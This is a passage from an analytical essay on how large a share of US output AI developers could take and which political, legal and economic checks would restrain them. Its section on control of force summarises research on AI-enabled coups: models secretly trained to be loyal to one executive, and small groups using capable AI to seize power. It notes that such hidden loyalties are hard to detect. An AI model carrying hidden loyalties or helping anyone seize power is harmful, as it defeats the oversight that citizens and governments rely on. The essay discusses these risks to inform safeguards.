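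|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1770 | 11% | Payments and customs duties, as a share of British state revenue | Bogart |
| American railroads | 1890 | 7% | Revenue, as a share of GDP | Rough estimate from receipts of $1bn |
| American oil industry | 1914 | 2.6% | Output from crude to retail, as a share of net national product | Williamson and colleagues |
| American finance | 1980 | 4.8% | Share of GDP | Greenwood and colleagues |
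| American finance and insurance | 2025 | 7.9% | Share of GDP | Advisor Perspectives |
| Norwegian oil and gas | 1995 | 13.5% | Fuel exports, as a share of GDP | Ross |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 0.2% | Revenue, as a share of US GDP | Rijo |
| Anthropic | 2026 | at most 0.09% | Revenue minus compute, as a share of US GDP | Sacra |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The East India Company's figure measures how much the state depended on it, which is a poor guide to its share of British output. The railroad figure would be lower if it measured value added, and the oil figure covers the whole industry, not just Standard Oil. The Anthropic rows leave out OpenAI, which publishes little, and Google, whose AI models are part of a much larger business. But even if all the developers together were several times Anthropic's size, they would still be smaller than the oil industry was in 1914.

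### Replacing labour

The main argument for a very large share is that AI developers sell a substitute for labour, and pay for labour is more than half of US GDP. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that if models could do any cognitive task, and with the right hardware any physical one, their market would be the entire economy. They cite an estimate that up to 49% of workers could eventually have at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. A task is exposed if AI could speed it up, which does not necessarily mean that AI could do the worker's job.

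Even widespread automation doesn't automatically give developers a large share. Roughly,

developers' share of GDP = share of GDP now paid for the work AI takes over × AI's price as a fraction of that pay × the part developers keep after paying for compute.

Suppose AI takes over work that now earns a quarter of GDP, and does it for a fifth of what the workers were paid. If developers keep 42 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, their share is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.42, or 2.1% of GDP. To reach 10% from the same work, they would have to charge about 95% of what the workers were paid. This calculation holds GDP fixed and ignores work that nobody was paid to do before, so the true share could be higher. It also assumes that developers can set their prices, which depends on how many rivals they have.

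### Fixed costs and scale

Vipra and Korinek expect few developers to compete in the market for the most capable models. A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, however many customers it has, and adapting the model to a new use costs much less. The developer can therefore spread the training cost over programming, copyediting, health advice and many other uses.

Suppose a model costs $10bn to train. A developer with $50bn in sales needs 20% of them to recover the cost, while one with $10bn needs all of them. The smaller firm either charges more or falls behind. Spending on computing power for leading models had been growing about threefold a year when Vipra and Korinek wrote, and if that continues, fewer and fewer companies will be able to afford it. They expected intense competition among less capable models, which are much cheaper to make.

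Running a model has cost more than this argument assumes. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown along with its sales, although Sacra notes that the total includes work other than serving customers, so it does not show what each sale costs. Being large is less of an advantage when each customer costs more to serve.

### Using AI to build better AI

Developers also use their own models to do research, which could widen a lead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that technological progress will speed up sharply once AI can replace human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about three times a year, and that improvements after training add roughly another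 factor of three. Together these equal a more than 30-fold increase in computing power each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI does as much as people do, total effort starts to grow at closer to AI's rate.

METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. That warning suggests that the rivals are doing the same, and a speed-up common to all developers does not by itself give any of them a larger share.

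Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains how it still might. If two countries are on the same path of accelerating growth and one has a GDP 50% larger than the other's, the larger country is about 14 years ahead when growth is 3% a year. If both keep to the path and GDP eventually doubles every two years, the larger country will still be 14 years ahead, but GDP will double seven times in that period, so its GDP will be 128 times the other's.

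The argument that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world works only if that country starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world would take the US share to 72%. Forethought's main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology, which is usually much easier than inventing it. It thinks the most likely outcome is that the leader could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

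A single company would have a much harder time. It would need a monopoly on the most capable AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots that could build copies of themselves, it would have to double them nine times before a rival caught up. With a nine-month lead, that means doubling every month. Forethought had estimated that doubling would take about a year after AI matches human abilities, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. According to a later note to the essay, the scenario is more plausible if the company starts with AI that has already improved itself greatly. Even then, the government would have strong reasons to step in.

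### Why innovators usually keep little

If AI follows the pattern of past technologies, most of the gains will go to people other than its developers. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2% of the value that new technology created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI raised US output by a fifth and developers kept 2% of the gain, they would earn 0.4% of today's GDP. At the same share, they would earn 10% of today's GDP only if AI's gains were worth five times today's GDP.

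The 2% is an average over many technologies, and it counts only profit above the ordinary return, so a developer's value added would be larger. A developer can also keep its model on its own computers and charge for each use, whereas rivals can buy a machine and take it apart. But 2% is far below the share that developers would need, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

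A sector's share of GDP can also shrink when its output becomes cheap and abundant. Everyone depends on farming, but it produces only about 1% of American output because its productivity rose much faster than demand for food. If AI makes some kinds of work nearly free, spending may shift to what remains scarce, such as land, energy and work that people prefer humans to do.

### Copies and price cuts

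Developers also face competition from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, as of 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

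A developer can charge a high price mainly for work in which the last few months of progress matter. That may be a lot of valuable work, and the amount will grow if progress speeds up. At twice the speed, a three-month lag leaves as large a gap in ability as a six-month lag did before. But developers can't easily keep their lead, because selling access to a model lets rivals train their own models on its answers.

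In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. In July 2026 the index for use of leading models was about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. The largest provider had 19%, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of use.

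The data come from OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the figures leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures also measure use rather than revenue, and customers pay much less for open-weight models. Revenue across the whole market is almost certainly more concentrated than use on OpenRouter.

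Anthropic's own sales are better evidence of competition. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600m compared with the second quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4bn, so lower prices reduced its growth by about a tenth.

### The chip makers' profits

For now, the largest windfall has gone to a supplier, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. It reported revenue of $115.8bn and net income of $65.3bn for the quarter it announced in November 2026, according to Xinhua. Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue. Nvidia's profit was almost four times Anthropic's revenue. At that rate, a year's profit would equal about 0.8% of US GDP, though Nvidia sells worldwide.

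Concentration is also greater among suppliers. Akimitsu finds that one firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing. TSMC in Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins these chips to their memory, which gives that market a concentration score of 8,100. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that American companies spend much of their AI investment on imports, so this investment adds less to US GDP than its size suggests.

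Compute is such a large part of a developer's costs that suppliers can take much of its profit by raising prices. A 10% increase in compute prices would have cost Anthropic nearly $1bn in the third quarter, about as much as its operating profit in the second. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5bn of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and $2bn of charges for matching employees' donations.

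The short-notice prices suggest that part of the suppliers' profit comes from a shortage. If chip factories and data centres catch up with demand, compute will get cheaper, but developers will keep the savings only if competition does not force them to pass them on to customers. Some companies, such as Google, will gain either way. Google builds its own models and also sells cloud computing to Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121bn on it.

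### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

The politics of AI will depend on who keeps the gains as well as how large they are. One dominant developer would bear the sector's full gain or loss from any rule and could lobby alone. A few rival developers might cooperate on rules that suit them all, such as a single national standard, and fight each other over the rest, as they did in the 2026 midterms. If competition spreads the gains among suppliers and users, the developers may have little to spend. Political influence would then go to chip makers, cloud companies and the industries that profit from cheap AI, some of which may still earn large rents.

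| Evidence | One dominant developer | A few rivals | Gains spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's share of spending on models | More than half and rising | Well below half, with a handful of firms taking most of the rest | Small, with many sellers |
| Price of a given ability a year after its release | Stays high | Falls, but stays well above the cost of compute | Falls close to the cost of compute |
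| Part of revenue left after compute | Large and rising | Moderate and fairly steady | Small |
| Time rivals need to match the best model | Getting longer | A steady number of months | Getting shorter |
| Control of AI computing power | One firm buys most of it | Several firms have large shares | Suppliers rent it to many buyers |

In late 2026, the evidence best fits a market with a few rivals that pay much of their revenue to powerful suppliers. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. A single quarter's decline is weak evidence, but if the decline continued after the expensive short-term contracts ended, it would suggest that customers and suppliers were taking the gains.

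The least visible route to dominance is for a developer to stop selling its best model and use it to run other businesses or do its own research. Its revenue from AI might then stay flat while its power grew. Its purchases of computing power, factories and other companies would probably reveal this, but usage figures and published prices would not.

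## Which checks would hold if AI developers took a large share of output

Each of the eight checks has restrained at least one rich industry, but only under certain conditions, which a much larger AI sector could change. The table shows what three possible shares of US output would mean at today's GDP of about $33 trillion. The tax figures assume that half of developers' value added is taxable profit, which is a guess, and that they pay the 21% federal corporate rate on it. For comparison, the federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year.

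| Developers' share of GDP | Value added per year | Size relative to US finance and insurance | Corporate tax | Share of current federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.33tn | 0.13 times | $35bn | 0.7% |
| 10% | $3.3tn | 1.3 times | $350bn | 7% |
| 30% | $9.9tn | 3.8 times | $1.04tn | 20% |

### Rival interests

The merchants and manufacturers who ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 were rich and well organised, and they did not depend on the company for their living. AI developers with a 1% share of GDP would have many opponents like them.

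*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how such opponents could disappear. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, expects competition with China and slow growth at home to push governments into exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. Governments would also help finance the companies, guard their models against theft and perhaps limit the number of competitors. The protected companies could borrow more cheaply than companies in other sectors, so they could buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that sell AI products.

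Developers could also take profits from industries without buying the companies in them. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier raises its price once the customer can no longer easily leave. Suppose an insurer spends $100m a year on claims staff and replaces them with AI that costs $20m. If all the leading developers then raise their prices together, the insurer will pay up to $100m, plus the cost of hiring and training staff again, before it goes back to using people. If one rival offers a slightly worse model for $30m, the others can't charge much more than that.

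Depending on an AI developer would give the insurer a strong reason to complain to Congress, as Illinois shippers did when they depended on a single railroad. But an AI developer could start selling insurance itself, whereas railroads rarely wanted to run their customers' farms. It could also refuse to serve customers who opposed it. Carvalho suggests that it could even give them a handicapped model, and that they would struggle to prove it. Suppliers are also unreliable opponents, since Nvidia gains when developers buy more chips, and Google sells computing power to Anthropic while competing with it.

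Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and events since he wrote in January 2025 fit it only partly. The White House hosted the launch of Stargate, a $500bn plan by OpenAI and its partners to build AI infrastructure. But the government has also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and investigated both Anthropic and OpenAI, which looks more like an attempt to control the industry than a merger with it. Carvalho accepts that developers would lose much of this power if advanced models became cheap to build, though companies selling popular products built on the models might gain some of it.

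If AI developers took 10% of GDP, rival interests would probably still limit their power, provided customers could switch between several developers. At 30%, the strongest remaining opponents would probably be the owners of chips, energy and land. They might push developers' profits down, but they might also settle for a share of them, as the East India Company's rivals did.

### Fiscal independence

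Britain stopped demanding loans from the East India Company once it could tax the whole country and borrow from the public at 3%. The US government has the same advantages today. Even if AI developers accounted for 10% of GDP, their corporate tax would supply a smaller share of revenue than the 11% that Britain got from the company in 1770.

Corporate tax on AI developers' profits may not make up for the taxes governments lose if AI replaces paid work. Across the OECD, taxes take about a third of the cost of employing someone (Wossnig 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). If $1 trillion moved from wages to developers' profits, a government taxing work at that rate would lose about $330bn and collect $210bn in corporate tax at 21%. It would recover some of the difference by taxing shareholders, but later and less reliably. AI developers also operate in many countries, and Irwin, Wu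 and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that they can move ownership of their models to subsidiaries in low-tax places.

Carvalho therefore expects governments to strike a deal with the AI sector over new taxes, which would give the sector a say in public spending. Congress can tax a company without its consent, so it would need a deal only if developers could credibly threaten to move or withhold something the country relied on. In 1781, the British government settled for much less than it wanted from the East India Company because it needed the company's army. The US government could be in a similar position if the AI sector reached 30% of GDP.

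Countries that import their AI would reach that point sooner. Wossnig simulates an economy in which the rent from AI equals about an eighth of output. In a country such as Britain, which would buy AI from American or Chinese owners, the rent goes abroad as licence fees, and foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. If the rent rises to a quarter of output or more, they end up owning almost all of the capital. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how the tax base could move abroad while the economy grows. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries with no leading AI developer of their own to tax or regulate.

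### Expiring privilege

The East India Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 because its charter had an end date and ministers could do without the monopoly. AI developers have no charter, and their advantages come from computing power, skilled staff and trade secrets, none of which lapses on a fixed date. A government can let a contract with a developer expire, but the company keeps its model and its other customers. So this check is missing whatever share of GDP AI developers take, unless a legislature creates it.

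### Electoral backlash

California voters ended the Southern Pacific's hold on state politics in 1910, after reformers had let them choose party candidates directly and public trials had shown how companies bought officials. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain the power of big technology companies and the AI they are developing. It argues that the people with the most political influence already tend to pay less than their fair share of tax.

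At the industry's present size, the evidence suggests that political checks still hold. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in November 2026, and the Senate earlier voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of the law on AI agents, accepts that a few companies may collect most of the gains from automation, but expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Leicht adds that Americans who fear losing their jobs have political power now. Their government could tax or expropriate the developers or restrict automation by law, which gives the companies and moderate politicians good reason to offer concessions early.

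These replies are strongest while developers are small. A sector at 10% of GDP could justify spending many times what a federal election costs, and nobody has tested spending on that scale. The crypto industry's failure in Ohio in 2026 suggests that money alone may not be enough against an angry electorate. At 30% of GDP, many voters might get their jobs, income support or news through the developers, and their votes are much harder to predict.

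Carvalho thinks elections won't be enough on their own, and proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. A legislator who never ran for office owes nothing to donors. But a company could still influence her by promising her a job after her term, as Zingales says companies already do with officials.

American elections also protect only Americans. When British voters and merchants opened the India trade in 1813, Indians had no say in the terms. People in countries without a leading developer could face the same problem, because they could not vote for the government that regulates the companies they depend on.

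### Legal restraint

Theodore Roosevelt's government could sue Standard Oil without going to Congress because the Sherman Act was already law. The government also has strong powers over AI developers today. According to Leicht, the Trump administration used export controls in a cybersecurity dispute with Anthropic in 2026, in effect cutting off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5, then a leading model.

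Data centres make such orders easier to enforce because they are large, fixed and visible, and need permits and a great deal of electricity. A model is only a file, which a company or a thief could copy abroad, but serving millions of customers with it takes a lot of computing power.

Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* reports on an August 2026 essay by the historian William Dalrymple, who argues that states can bring even a company with its own army under control. About 40% of MPs owned East India Company shares, he writes, yet the Crown took over the company's territories after the rebellion of 1857. He thinks the tools for dismantling corporate power still exist but governments lack the courage to use them.

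Dalrymple is right about the instruments, but his example is weaker than it looks. By 1858 the company had lost its trade and most of its independence, and the government took its territories only after a revolt had threatened the whole colony. When the company was stronger, in 1781, ministers backed down. The case shows that a state can take power from a weakened company after a disaster. Relying on a similar disaster to restrain AI developers would be risky, because they might be much harder to replace by then.

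Antitrust regulators may also overlook how much of the economy one person or company controls. They judge mergers mainly by their effect on consumers, while Carvalho wants them to consider this control. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a $100bn company, which buys 51% of ten companies worth $10bn each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1bn each. The investor now controls companies worth $300bn, with a claim to only about $90bn of their value. Carvalho expects lobbying by the AI sector to be the main obstacle to stricter rules.

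Government agencies' use of AI could weaken the courts' control over them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that judicial review assumes that human officials make decisions and can give reasons for them. If an agency relies on a developer's model to write and interpret its rules, judges may need the developer's help to understand the agency's work.

Breaking up an AI developer could create competition faster than the breakup of Standard Oil did in 1911. Standard Oil's refineries and pipelines went to companies that mostly sold in different regions, whereas every successor to an AI developer could receive a full copy of its best model. The copies would be out of date within months, so each successor would also need enough computing power and researchers to build new models.

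If AI developers took 1% of GDP, existing law would probably be enough to check them, provided a government wanted to use it. At 10%, a government might hesitate to disrupt a company that hospitals, banks and the army relied on, as governments did with the big banks in 2008. At 30%, a judgment against a developer would still be legally binding, but enforcing it could be very costly to the economy.

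### Substitution

Trucks took the railroads' most profitable short-distance business in the 1920s, and new oil fields in Texas gave Standard Oil rivals. In AI, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. Leicht doubts that open-weight models can keep up, because the cost of computing power is rising and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open releases. But the best open-weight model at the end of the year was still Chinese.

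Leicht has a better argument about work in which AI models compete directly with each other, such as financial trading and cyber defence. A model three months behind may be good enough to write an insurance letter, but a trader who uses it could lose to anyone with the newest one. Developers could keep charging high prices for this work even if other uses of AI became cheap.

Unlike the other checks, substitution largely determines how big the developers' share can get. To reach 10% of GDP by taking over work that now earns a quarter of GDP, developers that spent the same share of revenue on compute as Anthropic does would have to charge nearly what the workers were paid. They could not charge that much if customers had a cheaper alternative. If a few developers earned 30% of GDP, that would be strong evidence that substitution had already failed. Substitutes could still appear later, but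 railroads dominated their local markets for decades before trucks arrived.

### Need for people

Strikes by oil workers helped bring down the shah of Iran in 1979, but Hugo Chávez survived a similar strike in Venezuela because he could replace the strikers. Workers' power over a government or a company depends on how hard they are to replace, and AI developers sell products that can replace workers.

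In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. If AI could do every job more cheaply, the financial reason would disappear. A government that did not expect to tax pupils' future wages would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

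Drago and Laine compare this with oil states and think AI could be worse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other sources of income, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its army and ministries, and advanced AI could do much of that work too.

Evidence that Drago and Laine cite shows that money alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person, just over $8,000 a year, and each kept the same ruler from the 1970s on. Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who did this research, attribute the difference to how much each ruler feared being overthrown. Drago and Laine argue that surveillance and armed drones would make revolt much less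 frightening to rulers. Research that Carvalho cites gives this some support. It found that local governments in China bought facial recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced later protests.

In democracies, voting can protect people who bring in little government revenue. Most retired Americans are in this position, yet Congress has funded their pensions for decades. Old-age poverty fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, and one study cited by Carvalho attributes the entire fall to higher Social Security benefits. Politicians rarely dare to cut these benefits because older people vote. But pensioners also paid into the system when they worked and have working children who would otherwise support them, so they are an imperfect model for a population that no longer works at all.

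Economists also disagree about how much work AI will replace. Leicht points out that the industrial revolution mechanised much of what people then called work without leaving them idle. If AI developers took 1% of GDP, most employers would still need people, and the developers would still need their own researchers, whose objections helped to change OpenAI's political position in 2026. Workers would have less leverage if the share were 10%. If it reached 30% mainly because AI replaced labour, workers would have lost most of their economic leverage, and ordinary people would depend on their votes.

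### Control of force

The East India Company's army had more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak, twice as many as Britain's own army, according to Common Dreams. The British state nevertheless took it over in 1858. No AI developer has soldiers. In 2025 the US Army made technology executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, and Dalrymple thinks this puts them ahead of the East India Company's directors in one way. But reserve officers take orders from the army, so the commissions are weak evidence of a private threat to the state.

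*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more serious threat, the use of AI to seize power. People who seized power in the past needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Military robots and AI officials would remove much of that protection if they obeyed one person. A head of state could commission AI systems loyal only to him. An executive at an AI developer could secretly train models to be loyal to him before the army bought them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan an attack, hack weapons or outmanoeuvre its opponents.

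None of these routes requires a large share of GDP. A developer with 1% of GDP that supplied the models inside weapons would be more dangerous than one with 30% that sold office software. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic accepted a related concern, that a developer's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Buying from several suppliers, testing models for hidden loyalties and keeping people in command of weapons would help, though researchers cannot yet reliably detect loyalties that a skilled developer has tried to hide.

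The state now commands the police and the army, and no AI company could resist a court order by force. That could change as armies replace soldiers with AI, and the most serious threat could come from the government that commands them.

### A government that no longer needs its citizens

A government's power to tax or expropriate AI developers is reassuring only if citizens control the government. Suppose the US government owned the developers and half of their value added was profit. If their value added were 1% of GDP, the government would receive about $165bn a year, or 3% of its current revenue. At 10% of GDP it would receive $1.65 trillion, nearly a third, and at 30% almost $5 trillion, close to everything it now collects.

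Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the US government fully owned the AI developers and they took 10% of output, it would depend on AI for revenue about as much as Norway depends on oil. If they took 30%, it would depend on AI more than Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

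The history of oil suggests that nationalisation can make this problem worse. Andersen and Ross found that oil helped keep dictatorships in place mainly after governments took most of the profit from foreign companies. Established democracies fared better. But an elected leader who controlled the income from AI could also use AI for policing and administration, and so might need fewer people than Chávez did.

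Irwin and colleagues warn that governments living on AI taxes would lose their reason to look after citizens, and they want legislation before that happens. But the taxes they propose would also make governments more dependent on AI income. Governments could avoid this by paying much of the money directly to citizens, as Alaska does, and continuing to tax them to fund public services. They would then still need citizens' consent for their budgets, even though the money originally came from AI.

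### Licences that expire

A legislature could require a licence to train or sell the most capable models and, as with a fixed-term charter, let each licence lapse after, say, five years. The main advantage is that supporters would have to win a vote or persuade a regulator to renew a licence, so opponents would only have to block the renewal. Andrew Jackson could block the renewal of the Second Bank's charter with a veto, although both houses of Congress had voted for it.

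A licence can also protect the companies that hold it. The East India Company paid for several extensions of its charter with loans to the government, and AI developers might offer cheap services or data centres instead. Expensive licensing rules would discourage new competitors and open-weight models, which would weaken substitution as a check. Congress can remove a licence's expiry date, as it did for the Federal Reserve banks' charters in 1927.

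A government can realistically refuse to renew a developer's licence only if another developer could do the work. Licensing would therefore have to begin while several developers could replace each other, which they can now but might not be able to if AI developers accounted for 10% of GDP. It would also work better if the rules covered only the largest developers and barred the government from taking money for renewal.

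### Public wealth funds

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a fund that would pay dividends to the public and help pay for needs such as housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Large AI companies would have to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to the fund. A seven-member commission would run it, and the government would get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards (IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026)).

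*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a figure of about $7 trillion for the shares the fund would start with. If the fund followed Norway's rule and paid out 3% a year, it would have $210bn to spend, or about $600 for each American. The payment would be smaller than Alaska's $1,000 dividend in 2025, and the total would equal about 4% of federal revenue, so the government would still need its taxpayers. A fund ten times larger would pay about $6,000 each and could change the relationship between the government and the public.

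Supporters compare the plan with Norway's and Alaska's funds, but Cameron objects that technology companies differ greatly from the resource industries behind those funds. Norway's fund also holds foreign investments, so its managers have little reason to want weak rules at home, while the American fund would own half of the companies that the same government regulates. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that this would give the government a reason to keep the companies from ever failing. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may themselves want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), however, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of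 public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

Kimball's objection is strong if the dividend depends on a handful of companies. It would be weaker if the fund sold the shares gradually and bought a wide range of foreign and domestic investments. The fund could also give up its votes, but then it would do nothing to restrain the companies directly.

President Trump has also discussed public stakes with AI companies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that companies or shareholders could challenge a compulsory transfer of such stakes under the Constitution. If courts decided that the transfer took private property, the government would have to pay for it, and paying the market price would cancel most of the public's gain.

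A fund needs to exist before the money becomes large, because people who already receive the money will defend their share. Norway created its fund years before the first deposit, while Alaska spent its first $900m before creating one.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, an AI developer promises in advance to give away a rising share of any profits above an extremely high threshold. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), with thresholds set as shares of world output. A company might agree because the promise costs almost nothing unless its profits become that large.

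The East India Company made similar agreements with the British state. In 1781 it promised the government three-quarters of the profit left after a fixed dividend. In 1793 it agreed to repay its debts after paying its shareholders, but it never repaid most of them. A company can spend its money before its profits reach the agreed threshold, or find reasons to change the terms.

OpenAI originally promised to limit its investors' returns so that profits above the limit would benefit the public, but it removed the limit when it reorganised in 2025. A windfall clause would be more reliable as a contract that an independent body could enforce in court and that barred the developer from moving profits to another company. Developers would have to sign it before the profits arrive, and signing costs a leading developer more with every year of fast growth.

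### Taxes on AI income

Norway's 78% petroleum tax is the closest precedent for taxing AI profits, but Norway's oil has to be extracted in Norway, while a developer can sell its model from anywhere. Proposals in 2026 therefore focused on taxing use. Irwin and colleagues want a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. With a 10% tax, a developer would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charged for tokens. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens and report the tax due, and the developer would pay the government directly. Each country would tax the tokens used there.

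Wossnig reports several of Dave Friedman's objections to token taxes. Developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the work. Prices per token have also fallen about 200-fold a year. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would be 10% of a $10 price but 2,000% of a 5-cent price. Irwin and colleagues would avoid this problem by taxing a percentage of the price.

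Their plan has a different weakness in that it would exempt sales to other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax on that work, though replacing staff is what would reduce income tax revenue. A general sales tax on the insurer's customers might recover some of the money.

Wossnig concludes that token, robot and corporate taxes would largely miss the rent that foreign owners earned from AI. In his model, a country that imports AI needs to tax AI sales within its borders or licence fees as they leave. A country that owns the AI companies can rely more on progressive and wealth taxes. His model is more explicit about the economics than the token tax proposal, which still lacks estimates of who would ultimately pay. However, his model assumes that the rent takes the form of a licence fee.

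Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. It would raise about $2bn a year from Anthropic at its present size. If developers' revenue reached 10% of GDP, it would raise about $100bn, around 2% of current federal revenue. A small tax would give the government a working system whose rate Congress could raise later, though it would not replace lost taxes on wages. Congress could pass it most easily while developers were still too small for the tax to matter much.

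### Access to advanced models

Nineteenth-century governments made railroads and grain warehouses serve the public on fair terms. A similar rule for AI would require leading developers to sell their best models to all lawful customers at published prices, with limits for dangerous uses. It would protect rival interests, since a company could oppose the developers in politics without losing a service it needed.

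The rule would need inspectors who could compare what different customers receive, because a weaker model is much harder to detect than a high freight rate. Congress banned secret railroad rebates in 1887 and had to strengthen the ban in 1903. The government would have to follow the rule too, or it could punish its opponents by taking away their access. The best time to introduce the rule is before most companies have reorganised around one or two developers.

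Carvalho also wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that no foreign company or government can cut them off. Leicht thinks this would leave them with expensive, inferior models and industries that could not compete. Both may be right, but about different uses. A country could buy the best models for its factories and keep an open-weight model on its own computers for hospitals, courts and the army. The open-weight model could give the country some bargaining power without being the best, but the country would need to have enough chips to run it before a dispute began.

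### Verdicts on the eight checks

The table gives a verdict on whether each check would hold if governments adopted none of these safeguards. The verdicts are for the United States unless noted otherwise, and they assume that elections and courts still work when developers reach each share of output.

| Check | About 1% of GDP | About 10% | About 30% | How firm the verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
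| Rival interests | Holds | Holds if customers can switch developers | Weak, with owners of chips, energy and land as the main opponents | Fairly firm at 1%, much less so above |
| Fiscal independence | Holds, but weaker in countries that import AI | Strained if wages fall | Fails without new taxes | Moderate, since it depends on how much labour AI replaces |
| Expiring privilege | Missing | Missing | Missing | Firm, though a new law could change it |
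| Electoral backlash | Holds | Probably holds | Unknown | Moderate, since the best AI evidence comes from one election year |
| Legal restraint | Holds if the government wants to act | Slower and more costly | Doubtful if the economy depends on one company | Moderate |
| Substitution | Holds | Already weak if a few developers earn this much | Has mostly failed | Fairly firm, because strong substitutes would keep the share low |
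| Need for people | Holds | Weaker | Mostly fails, except through votes | Weak, because nobody knows how much work AI will replace |
| Control of force | Holds against companies | Depends on who controls military AI | Depends on who controls military AI | Firm today, weak for later years |
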